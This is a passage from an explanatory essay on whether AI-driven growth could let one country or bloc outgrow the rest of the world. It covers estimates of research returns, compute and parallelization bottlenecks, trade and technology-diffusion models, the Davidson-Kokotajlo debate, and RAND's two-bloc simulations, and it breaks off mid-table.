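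A more important assumption concerns how tasks combine. Both the paper's calibration and the simplified version use a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one task can always compensate for less of another. If AI does 5% of tasks and its labor grows a millionfold, total effort doubles, because 1,000,000^0.05 is about 2. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, speeding up 5% of the work without limit makes the whole only about 5% faster. The paper acknowledges that when some tasks are bottlenecks in this way, abundant AI labor loses its effect on output, and growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. It finds that fast enough automation does prevent this, but the six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out.

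They describe their result as a statement about possibility, and note that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to blow up. (One of them, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research before he moved there.)

### Estimates of r

The usual way to estimate r is to compare two growth rates. When technology grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology. So r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, r is 1.

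| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Training efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition test | 1.4 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 |
| Chip technology | about 5 |

Forethought takes the software figures in this table from the research group Epoch AI. These figures all measure efficiency, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They miss the new abilities that AI software also gains, and accounting for those raises the estimate of r. Some progress also came from experiments on a growing stock of chips. AI labor alone would achieve less, so correcting for this lowers the estimate. After adjusting for both, Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

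A companion study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for returns to research. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months, with a confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The cost of running them halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson choose a doubling time between these two figures, six months, for the efficiency of both training and running.

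Doubling every six months means a fourfold improvement each year. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that AI companies' staff have grown two- to threefold a year. If staff were the only research input, r would be between 1.3 and 2. The companies' stock of chips has grown even faster, so counting chips as an input lowers the estimate. Eth and Davidson also cite a study of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of algorithm families had barely improved in decades. AI software's progress might prove less exceptional than its recent record suggests.

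*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that the two estimates draw heavily on the same 2024 study, so their agreement adds little confidence.

Estimates of r depend heavily on the data used. Cunningham and colleagues take r as about 1 because software efficiency, staff and experimental chips have all roughly tripled each year. Other estimates in their review put annual efficiency gains between 1.5-fold, for small models, and 10-fold, for everything that goes into an AI system. With inputs tripling, this range alone would put r between 0.4 and 2.1. Research inputs may also have started growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If software progress didn't speed up by as much, r is lower than the older data imply.

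Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached a similar conclusion in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all have wide ranges that include values above and below 1, and they consider the input and output data very imperfect. They find a software explosion plausible and hard to rule out.

Forethought gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating once AI does all the research, about 65% for better chip designs alone, and about 80% for robots building more chips. The chip-design figure starts from the r of 5. People do perhaps 60% of the work in chip research, which lowers r to 3. Better chips also let companies train more capable AI, which roughly doubles it to 6. Forethought then cuts it to 4 because easy discoveries run out, and lowers it further because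 some experts think chips are nearing fundamental limits. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so any improvement in the robots pushes r past 1, unless raw materials become scarce faster than innovation can compensate.

Because the r values are additive, the odds rise to about 75% when the software and chip design loops work together and to about 90% when all three do. Forethought presents these figures as rough judgments that leave out regulation and other human choices. It also points out that the r values are correlated, because if extra intelligence doesn't help research much, all three loops are weak.

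### Experiments need chips too

The software threshold assumed that research effort is just the number of AI researchers. AI research also requires experiments, which use computing power. One estimate in the review by Cunningham and colleagues is that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a region has a fixed number of chips, its AI researchers could run out of computing power to test their ideas.

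Economists often describe this with a formula in which a single parameter, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace another. Let X be computing power for experiments and L be research labor, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight:

Effort = (½X^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ goes to zero as labor becomes unlimited, and effort can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). This limit is about 1,000 with ρ = −0.1, 32 with ρ = −0.2, and only 4 with ρ = −0.5. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a maximum speedup of around 30, close to the limit for ρ = −0.2, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. The article also quotes Epoch AI's admission that it knows of no good estimate of ρ.

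The limit might not hold if better software also makes experiments cheaper. An experiment that needs half as much computing power can run twice as often, so X and L would both grow in proportion to A. If doubling both inputs doubles effort, then effort is again proportional to AC, and growth accelerates when r is above 1. Eth and Davidson make a similar argument, noting that past improvements in algorithms made both experiments and training runs more efficient. They add that each new generation of AI might take months to train, but better algorithms could shorten the training runs.

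But the most useful experiments may become larger as AI systems do. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports research at the University of Chicago that found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and validate.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capabilities equal min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. Software stops helping once A exceeds T. If two regions with fixed chips both reached that point, the ratio of their capabilities would be the square of the ratio of their computing power. A region with twice as much computing power would be four times as capable, regardless of whose software was better. According to the same paper, there is strong evidence that algorithmic progress favors large scale, but researchers may have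 found such algorithms mainly because their companies were scaling up. If companies had stopped buying more, they might have looked for algorithms that suit a fixed number of chips.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even unlimited chips might not let research speed up without limit. In the standard model, with any λ above zero, a region can make technology advance as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions this with the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. However many of today's engineers they hire, they can't double it in ten minutes, because people have to find improvements, install them and test them in several rounds.

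He therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which is whatever lets researchers divide work and combine the results. One example is an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The effective amount of research is limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer.

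This gives three possible outcomes once AI does the research. If parallelization improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the old threshold still holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In the third case, two regions on the same path would behave as they do under Romer's ceiling on the growth rate, and the leader's advantage would level off at a finite ratio.

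So an r above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion in this model, although an r below 1 still rules one out when other inputs are fixed. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. Copies can start with identical knowledge and share experiment logs directly, which might allow a large one-time jump in the number that can usefully work together. AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of copies, for example if each copy becomes more intelligent. But today's copies of one AI model tend to think alike, and he comments that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

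Hardly anyone has measured any of this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

### Is the software loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close AI companies are to the threshold. Their condition multiplies r by two other numbers:

r × (rise in research effort per 1% rise in AI capabilities) × (rise in capabilities per 1% rise in software efficiency) > 1

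with both rises in percent. When E = AC, the last two factors multiply to exactly 1, because research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the condition becomes r above 1. Measuring the factors separately avoids having to assume that AI can already replace researchers.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capabilities by combining scores from many AI tests. Making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. With r = 1, growth would therefore keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

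The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. The authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The estimate also covers only staff productivity, and staff are only one input to research. If wages are a third of research spending, quadrupling staff productivity raises research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

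To meet the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort almost 12-fold. In a survey, Anthropic's staff have since claimed a gain of about that size from the company's best internal model. But that model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so it would need a larger gain to meet the threshold, and METR considered the survey very weak evidence.

The average may understate the recent effect, though, because Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, the gain would have been about 17% a point, which is above the threshold. They conclude that feedback isn't currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but don't rule it out in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find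 the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which buys more chips and data. These additional loops can only make acceleration easier to reach. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to work more slowly than the software loop and haven't yet estimated their strength. Public opposition could weaken them. In the United States, local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

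Software progress could also accelerate without accelerating output. AI may get better at improving algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, without getting much better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. It may even improve only some of the algorithms. If two steps in training an AI system use equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, however good that step becomes. A region that led in AI software would then improve its software rapidly for a while, but its share of combined output might hardly change.

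## When regions pool their output or copy each other's technology

The two-region result assumes that the regions are isolated, but real economies trade and copy each other's inventions. If several regions pool their output, their growth rate depends on the size of the whole group. Suppose the United States, with about a quarter of world output, stops trading, and all the other countries form a single economy with the remaining three-quarters. The combined economy is now the leader, with three times American output. With β = 1, it reaches 99% of world output after growing 49-fold, and American output has risen by only half when the combined economy's output becomes infinite.

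### The leader needs more than half

Once countries trade, the bigger trading bloc grows faster, regardless of which country is the largest. A region that faces all the others combined therefore has to start with more than half of total output to pull ahead. Davidson makes this point in Forethought's post as the first qualification to his basic argument.

The condition assumes that k is the same on both sides. A country with a quarter of output could still win if its k were more than three times everyone else's with β = 1, or more than 1.7 times with β = 0.5. The condition also assumes that the others unite. If the world splits into three isolated blocs with 40%, 35% and 25% of output, the first one wins unless the other two merge, which gives them 60%.

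Davidson thinks a single country could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is already 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1/3 to 8/3, the share would reach 73%. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. Britain is a loose precedent, because it started small and could sell to a world many times its size, while a country that already produces a quarter of world output has less room to grow that way. The case for a bloc doesn't depend on this precedent, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

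### What it costs to stop trading

A region with more than half of output can threaten to cut itself off, without actually doing so, and then accept only the trades that preserve its lead. Those trades must give it more than half of the gain. Suppose the leader produces 60 units out of 100 and trade adds 10 more. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the leader has 65 out of 110, and its share drops to 59%. It has to take at least six of the ten extra units to keep its share from falling.

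The threat also has to be credible, and no country makes everything it needs. In Davidson's example, if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines before it could produce more advanced chips. He supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third, in which case a country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half.

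That conclusion depends on the losses being equal. The other regions could keep trading among themselves, so they would probably lose less. If a leader with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of it and the others lose half of theirs, each side is left with 20% of the original total and the lead is gone. A bloc that included the Netherlands and Taiwan would avoid much of this problem, and Davidson considers his argument stronger for a bloc than for a country.

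He thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one. The leader's output would never fall, but for a while it would grow more slowly than it could have. He argues that if output is doubling every year or even every week, a few weeks of slower growth is a small sacrifice for dominance.

Under the hyperbolic equation, how much a group loses by leaving the pool depends on when it leaves. Suppose a fully pooled world grows at 3% a year with β = 1, which puts its blow-up date 33 years away. If a group with 51% of output leaves at once, its growth rate drops to 1.5% and its blow-up date moves out to 65 years. In year 30 its members are 1.8 times as rich as at the start, compared with ten times if they had stayed. If the group instead leaves when the world is growing at 100% a year, with one year left before blow-up, leaving delays its blow-up date by just under a year.

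A group that waits to leave the pool loses less by leaving, but it has less growth left in which to pull ahead. By the time the pooled world grows at 100% a year, its output has risen 33-fold. If output can rise only 1,000-fold in total, the share of a group that leaves at that point peaks at 69% of total output, compared with 98% if it had left at the start.

### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Davidson also raises a political objection to his own argument. If 100 people each controlled 1% of output, any 51 of them could form a bloc, stop trading with the other 49 and outgrow them. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited into the first bloc should worry about being left out of the second. People who foresee this might prefer that no group ever outgrow the rest, and countries in a trading bloc might reason the same way.

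He gives four replies. A bloc may take the risk, as coup leaders do even though they set a precedent for their own overthrow. A shared ideology, such as democracy, may hold the bloc together and leave no subgroup with an equally strong cause of its own. AI may let members commit credibly never to split. If the winner is a single country, its government can stop 51% of the economy from breaking away. He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing.

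The reply about government assumes the government stays in charge. A commenter on the post pointed out that governments get much of their power from their populations. If a small group of AI owners came to hold nearly all the wealth, it isn't clear who would stop them from leaving.

Another reply to this objection is that a second round of divergence would require a great deal of growth. With β = 1, the winners of a 51-to-49 split have to grow their output 2,400-fold before they have 99% of the total. If they then split 26 to 25, the larger side needs another 2,450-fold, so the two rounds together take almost six million-fold growth. With β = 0.5, even the first round takes about 200,000-fold. Members of a bloc who expect growth to run out after a thousandfold increase therefore have little reason to fear a second round. The objection is more serious if output can grow a billionfold, as it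 might if the economy used most of the sun's energy, because that is enough for two full rounds at β = 1.

### Sharing only part of what each region knows

Between complete isolation and a single pooled economy, regions learn some of what the others discover. With β = 1, let s be the weight that one region's output has in the other's growth:

g_L = k(Y_L + sY_F)

g_F = k(Y_F + sY_L)

With s = 0 the regions are isolated. With s = 1 both growth rates depend on the same total, so they are equal and the output ratio never changes. For anything in between, subtract the second equation from the first:

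g_L − g_F = k(1 − s)(Y_L − Y_F)

The leader still grows faster, though sharing shrinks its advantage by the factor 1 − s. Dividing this difference by g_L gives the rate at which the ratio Q changes as the leader's output grows:

(% change in Q) / (% change in Y_L) = (1 − s)(Q − 1)/(Q + s)

This integrates exactly. The quantity (Q − 1)^(1+s)/Q^s grows in proportion to Y_L^(1−s). When Q is large, that quantity is close to Q, so Q grows roughly as Y_L^(1−s).

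Without sharing, the follower's output is still finite when the leader's becomes infinite. With any sharing (s > 0), the leader's output raises the follower's growth rate, so both outputs become infinite on the same date. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's still tends to infinity, because the follower's output grows only as Y_L^s. With s = 0.5, the follower's output grows about 100-fold while the leader's grows 10,000-fold.

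The table starts from a 10% lead.

| Sharing (s) | Growth the leader needs to reach 99% | Leader's share after 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980-fold | 99% |
| 0.25 | 21,600-fold | 92% |
| 0.5 | 10 million-fold | 69% |
| 0.9 | 10^39-fold | 53% |
| 1 | never | 52% |

In theory, unless regions share fully, the leader ends up with essentially all output. But if output can grow only a thousandfold, a follower that benefits from half the leader's knowledge keeps almost a third of the total.

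These equations treat both regions alike, but a leader might learn from others while keeping its own discoveries secret. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a race of this kind between AI projects, in which each project uses its own secret discoveries plus everything that anyone has made public. The project with the most secret discoveries makes the fastest progress, so it can pull away even though the rest of the world combined discovers more.

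If one region uses the other's technology but hoards its own, the first of the two-region equations stays the same and s becomes zero in the second. The hoarding region then grows faster whenever Y_L is more than (1 − s)Y_F. With s = 0.5, it needs more than a third of combined output to do so. With s above two-thirds, a quarter is enough, so the United States could outgrow a united rest of the world that published its research and got nothing back.

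The obvious response for the rest of the world would be to stop publishing. Kokotajlo thinks a coalition to share AI research would be harder to hold together than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. He also notes that refusing to sell its technology slows a hoarder down, because it loses the income.

### Copying at a fixed speed

In another economic model of how technology spreads, the follower catches up faster the further behind it is. Nelson and Phelps introduced the standard version in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They started from the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner because they could tell promising ideas from bad ones.

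Nelson and Phelps offered two models of how technology spreads. In the first, the technology in use is the best that existed a fixed number of years earlier, and the lag is shorter where managers have more education. When the lag is fixed in years, an accelerating leader always pulls away from its followers. Nelson and Phelps weren't satisfied with this model because it ignores that people have more reason to adopt a new technique when it is more profitable.

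In their second model, the follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year. If A_L is the best technology available, A_F the technology in use, and m the fraction (their m depends on education), then

A_F' = m(A_L − A_F)

If the best technology improves at a constant rate g, the gap settles at the point where both improve equally fast:

A_L/A_F = 1 + g/m

Let the copying rate m be 10% a year. When the frontier advances at 2% a year, the best technology ends up 1.2 times as good as the follower's. At 30% a year it ends up 4 times as good, and at 300% a year, 31 times. So a follower that copies at a fixed rate falls further behind as the frontier's growth speeds up.

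Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, let the follower make discoveries as well as copy. They compare two forms of copying. In the exponential form, copying adds m(Q − 1) to the follower's growth rate, where Q is now the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. This boost has no upper limit, so if the leader's growth rate is constant, the follower always ends up growing just as fast.

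In the logistic form, copying adds m(1 − 1/Q) to the follower's growth rate, so it never adds more than m. The idea is that technology far ahead of the follower's own is hard to use, for example because the follower lacks the machines or skills it requires. If the follower's own growth rate plus m is less than the leader's growth rate, the follower never catches up, and the ratio of its technology to the leader's goes to zero.

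They tested both on productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data favored the logistic form. According to their estimates, a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This isn't independent confirmation, because the threshold comes from the same data, and Benhabib and Spiegel themselves say it isn't a formal test. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. (These figures are from a draft of the chapter that Benhabib and Spiegel (2005) published in the *Handbook of Economic Growth*.)

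In these models the leader grows at a constant rate. To see what happens when it accelerates, let each region's own growth rate be kY, as in the two-region model with β = 1, and add copying to the follower's. (This uses output as a stand-in for technology.) The leader's proportional lead, Q − 1, then grows at the rate

g_L − m in the logistic form, and g_L − mQ in the exponential form.

The leader's lead shrinks while its growth rate is below m. In the logistic form, the lead starts to grow once the leader's growth rate passes m, and in the exponential form this happens slightly later. Hyperbolic growth exceeds any fixed rate before the blow-up date, so the leader eventually pulls away in both forms. The table gives the output ratio for a leader that starts 10% ahead, growing at 3% a year, with m at 10% a year.

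| Year | Leader's output (start = 1) | No copying | Logistic copying | Exponential copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0 | 10 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 33.0 | 100 | 11 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 33.3 | 1,000 | 101 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 33.33 | 10,000 | 1,001 | 37 | 30 |

The lead first falls from 10% to about 3% by year 23, and an observer then would reasonably conclude that the two regions were converging. To reach 99% of total output, the leader has to grow about 27,000-fold with logistic copying or 34,000-fold with exponential copying, compared with 980-fold without copying. If growth stopped after a thousandfold increase, the leader would have about 80% of the total.

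Davidson cites the rapid catch-up growth of Japan and China in the twentieth century as evidence that copying works. Copying does work when the frontier advances at 2% a year, but the table shows why these cases don't show what would happen if the frontier advanced at 300% a year.

### Why the lag has to shrink as growth speeds up

The leader's output divided by the follower's equals the factor by which the leader grows during the lag. This ratio stays bounded only if the lag shrinks in proportion to the leader's doubling time, which keeps the follower the same number of doublings behind. A follower that stays three doublings behind has an eighth of the leader's output, so the leader has 89% of their combined output.

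With partial sharing, the ratio between the leader and the follower goes to infinity even though the follower's lag in years shrinks to zero. The lag shrinks because both regions reach infinity on the same date. Near that date, the follower needs almost all the remaining time to reach the leader's current level, and the leader doubles more and more times during that lag.

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that if AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, a lead of four months to three years would be as decisive as a 30-year lead had once been, and that the leading project could plausibly keep such a lead. In his own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he says he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

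He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top, as in the isolated two-region model. Shared discoveries are like a wind that pushes both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, the leader's distance still grows slightly, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically because both cars cover the same ground much faster. So keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up tenfold is about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century. He withdrew his claim that the leader would probably keep its lead, but still held that a short lead becomes more valuable as progress speeds up.

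A hypothetical example shows why the speed of copying matters. Suppose copying takes two years today, while output grows at 3% a year, and growth then becomes a hundred times as fast.

| Growth rate | Time to copy | Output ratio | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 years | 1.06 | 51.5% |
| 300% | 2 years | 403 | 99.8% |
| 300% | 10 weeks (10 times faster) | 1.8 | 65% |
| 300% | 1 week (100 times faster) | 1.06 | 51.5% |

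The follower can avoid being left far behind even if copying speeds up less than growth does. With these numbers, the leader gets a 99% share only if growth speeds up at least 77 times as much as copying. If copying takes seven years today, about as long as slow adopters took to follow fast ones with earlier technologies, the required factor is 22.

### Would copying speed up too?

In a debate with Davidson in the comments on Forethought's post, Kokotajlo repeated a claim from his 2019 article that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, however much AI speeds up research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. If a leading country progressed a hundred times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new product and work out how to make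 it, and by then it would be obsolete.

Kokotajlo also expects leaks to stop. Once AI systems do the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, and nobody can plant a human spy in an organization made up of AI systems. He thinks it would be easy to stop the AIs from leaking, and that a country with better AI would be much harder to hack. During the industrial revolution, by contrast, England passed laws to keep its technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out anyway. Kokotajlo attributes this to the difficulty of keeping secrets across a whole economy for decades.

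Davidson replied that copying should speed up along with everything else. In an economy that grows a hundred times as fast, goods reach other countries sooner and firms adopt new products sooner. If AI designs new technology a hundred times as fast, he sees no reason it wouldn't speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with clues the inventor didn't have. He agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thinks they account for a small part of how technology spreads. His example is OpenAI's o1, an AI model that works through problems at length before answering. Its announcement included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, which he thinks made similar systems much easier for others to build.

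Kokotajlo and Davidson were picturing different followers. Kokotajlo imagined one country with superintelligent AI and others with only people, though he accepted that copying might also speed up nearly a hundredfold if Germany, France and Brazil each had its own superintelligent workforce. Davidson imagined followers that used Chinese AI a few months behind the frontier or bought access to American AI.

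Kokotajlo used the assumptions in *AI 2027* to estimate the gap between the leader and a follower six months behind. When the leader's AI speeds up research a hundredfold, AI that is six months older does research at roughly a hundredth of that speed. If the older AI is slower at reverse-engineering by the same factor, the gap is slightly above the 77-fold threshold in the example. He doesn't treat the estimate as precise, and he calls the scenario his "extremely unconfident best guess". Davidson conceded that with a gap this large, it was "pretty plausible" that Germany couldn't copy fast enough using Chinese AI.

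Kokotajlo says that even a follower that needs only a month or two to copy a product would probably end up with an outdated one. That may be true, but the shorter the lag, the less the follower falls behind in output. At 300% growth, a leader two months ahead has 62% of the total. For a two-month lead to give it 99%, output would have to double about every nine days.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how long the gap in AI would last. Davidson expects the software intelligence explosion to level off, after which other countries would have AI about as good as the leader's. If the build-up of robots and factories still had years to go, they could catch up in that time. Kokotajlo expects the software explosion and the build-up to overlap, so that by the time other countries had good enough AI, the leader would already have more than half of the useful physical capital and could cut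 them off and outgrow them. He also suspects that a leader with superintelligent AI would use its head start to slow its rivals down. Davidson considers the possibility of indefinite sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

In practice, they disagree about the more-than-half condition. Davidson accepts that a leader could outgrow everyone else if it gained more than half of the world's capital within six months of the end of the software explosion. But he doubts anyone can know whether robots and factories will be doubling at least every three months by then.

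### Factories on foreign soil

Davidson expects technology to spread mainly through trade rather than theft. AI that can do cognitive but not physical work is most valuable when combined with people, machines and raw materials. Most of those are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their systems abroad. An American AI might show workers in German factories how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Each generation of robots would build the next in the same place, so production would stay spread across the world.

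In the two-region equations, this is close to full sharing. The leader's technology raises output abroad as much as at home, so the leader's share of world output hardly changes. But a country's share of income can differ from its share of output. A single American company selling AI at monopoly prices could take most of the profit from German factories, while the German firms might keep most of it if several American companies competed. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could use their profits to buy up the world's factories over time.

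Kokotajlo agrees that the factories would be abroad but doubts that it matters. He points out that European colonizers also built factories, mines and railroads on other people's land, often through ordinary trade, and that this didn't make the locals equal partners. Davidson calls the comparison chilling, but replies that the output would count as German, so the German government could tax it, and that firms with rare knowledge would have bargaining power. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company and wait six months for a rival AI company to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI would find a way around any single company, for instance by buying it or hiring away its suppliers. Davidson answers that ASML's suppliers took many years to produce what went into its factories, so starting again would take months even with great gains in efficiency.

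### What blocking diffusion would take

If copying does keep pace, a leader can outgrow the world only by stopping the copying, and Davidson thinks this might be extremely hard. Catching spies wouldn't be enough. When a company sells access to its AI over the internet, foreign developers can train their own systems on its answers. They can also buy chips, phones and robots and take them apart. Davidson notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

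The larger problem is domestic, because American companies would want to sell their technology abroad and the government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Each ban would make the United States poorer while raising its share of future world output, and it might send foreign customers to Chinese AI companies. Excluding other democracies from trade would also conflict with many Americans' values.

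Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. Of the two ways he describes, the more likely is that the United States and its allies extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that a bloc led by China does the reverse. The US-led bloc already has more than half of world output, and a bloc doesn't have to stop technology from spreading among its own members.

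A small group that wants power for its own sake could stage a coup and, with obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy, block any sale without having to persuade companies or voters. A single company that outgrew the rest of the world would also find secrecy easier than a country would, because it decides for itself what to sell.

Davidson says he is more uncertain about diffusion than about any other part of the argument. He doesn't know how fast technology would spread after AGI, how much effort it would take to stop the spread, or whether any country would make that effort.

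## What RAND's two-bloc simulations found

Whether a lead grows or fades depends on how fast copying, research and investment happen, and nobody knows these speeds well. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the policy research organization RAND, modeled a leading bloc and a following bloc. He ran the model 4,000 times with random settings that covered a wide range of values for each speed. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the lead faded.

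Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. Even a small lead counts if it is growing this way. He leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into military or political power.

### Three gaps that feed each other

In this model, AI can do any job a person can, so a bloc's labor is its human workers plus its AI workers. The leader can be ahead in technology (how good its AI is), deployment (how much AI labor it has at work) and hardware (chips, data centers and power). The model measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the other bloc's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

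Once the head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

Change in technology gap = technology feedback × technology gap + learning × deployment gap in use

Change in deployment gap = adoption × technology gap − deployment catch-up × deployment gap − hardware penalty

Change in hardware gap = reinvestment × income gap − hardware catch-up × hardware gap

If technology feedback is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away. At a value of −0.14, the technology gap halves about every five years. If the feedback is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the gap grows faster as it widens.

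Learning is what a bloc gains from running AI at scale, such as data on how the systems perform. Adoption is the extra use that better AI attracts. The hardware penalty applies when the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead. The hardware gap then also determines the effective deployment gap, because a bloc can't learn from AI it lacks the chips to run.

The income gap reflects differences in technology, deployment and ordinary capital. If the leader's technology is twice as good and nothing else differs, its income is about 1.6 times the follower's at first, and twice the follower's once investors build up the leader's capital in response. Capital responds at once in half of the runs and gradually in the other half.

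Income here is output per person, so a 100-fold gap gives the leader 99% of combined output only if the two populations are equal. If the follower has four times as many people, the leader has 96%. Size plays no other role in the model, so a bloc with better AI pulls away just as quickly whether it is the smaller or the larger one. Under g = kY^β, by contrast, the size of the economy drives the divergence.

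### When a lead fades and when it compounds

The lead always compounds at Sytsma's settings when technology feedback is positive. It can still compound when the feedback is negative if the gaps reinforce each other strongly enough.

Suppose hardware is plentiful. Better AI gets more use, and more use makes the AI better. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it makes the lead grow if

learning × adoption > technology catch-up × deployment catch-up

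where technology catch-up is the technology feedback with its sign reversed. If both leads would close at 20% a year when left alone, the right-hand side is 0.04, so learning and adoption only have to be a little above 0.2 each.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI just because its AI is better. It can still spend its higher income on chips, which let it deploy more, learn more and earn more. With capital that adjusts quickly, this loop wins if

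learning × reinvestment > technology catch-up × (hardware catch-up − reinvestment)

With both catch-up rates at 20% and reinvestment at 0.05, the blocs diverge only if learning is above 0.6. If the leader doubles its reinvestment, learning of 0.2 is enough. A chip shortage therefore slows the leader but doesn't necessarily prevent divergence, because the follower has less income to spend on chips.

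In one illustrative run, all three leads fade at 20% a year when left alone, and an AI worker is no more productive than a person. Learning and adoption are very strong, at 0.9 each. Within 20 years, the income gap grows about as large as in Sytsma's example of an intelligence explosion, his term for positive technology feedback.

Every term in these rules is proportional to a gap, so the model is linear in logarithms (with a switch when hardware runs short). In a run that diverges, the logarithm of the ratio eventually grows exponentially, so the ratio grows faster than exponentially. But it stays finite at every date, whereas hyperbolic growth has a blow-up date.

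For example, suppose the logarithmic gap grows exponentially at a combined rate of 0.3 a year. A 10% lead takes a little over nine years to become fivefold and only another three and a half to become 100-fold. A 1% lead reaches 100-fold about seven and a half years later than a 10% lead. A smaller head start therefore delays the leader's dominance but doesn't prevent it.

### The settings and the results

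Sytsma drew each uncertain setting independently from a range in which every value was equally likely.

| Setting | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
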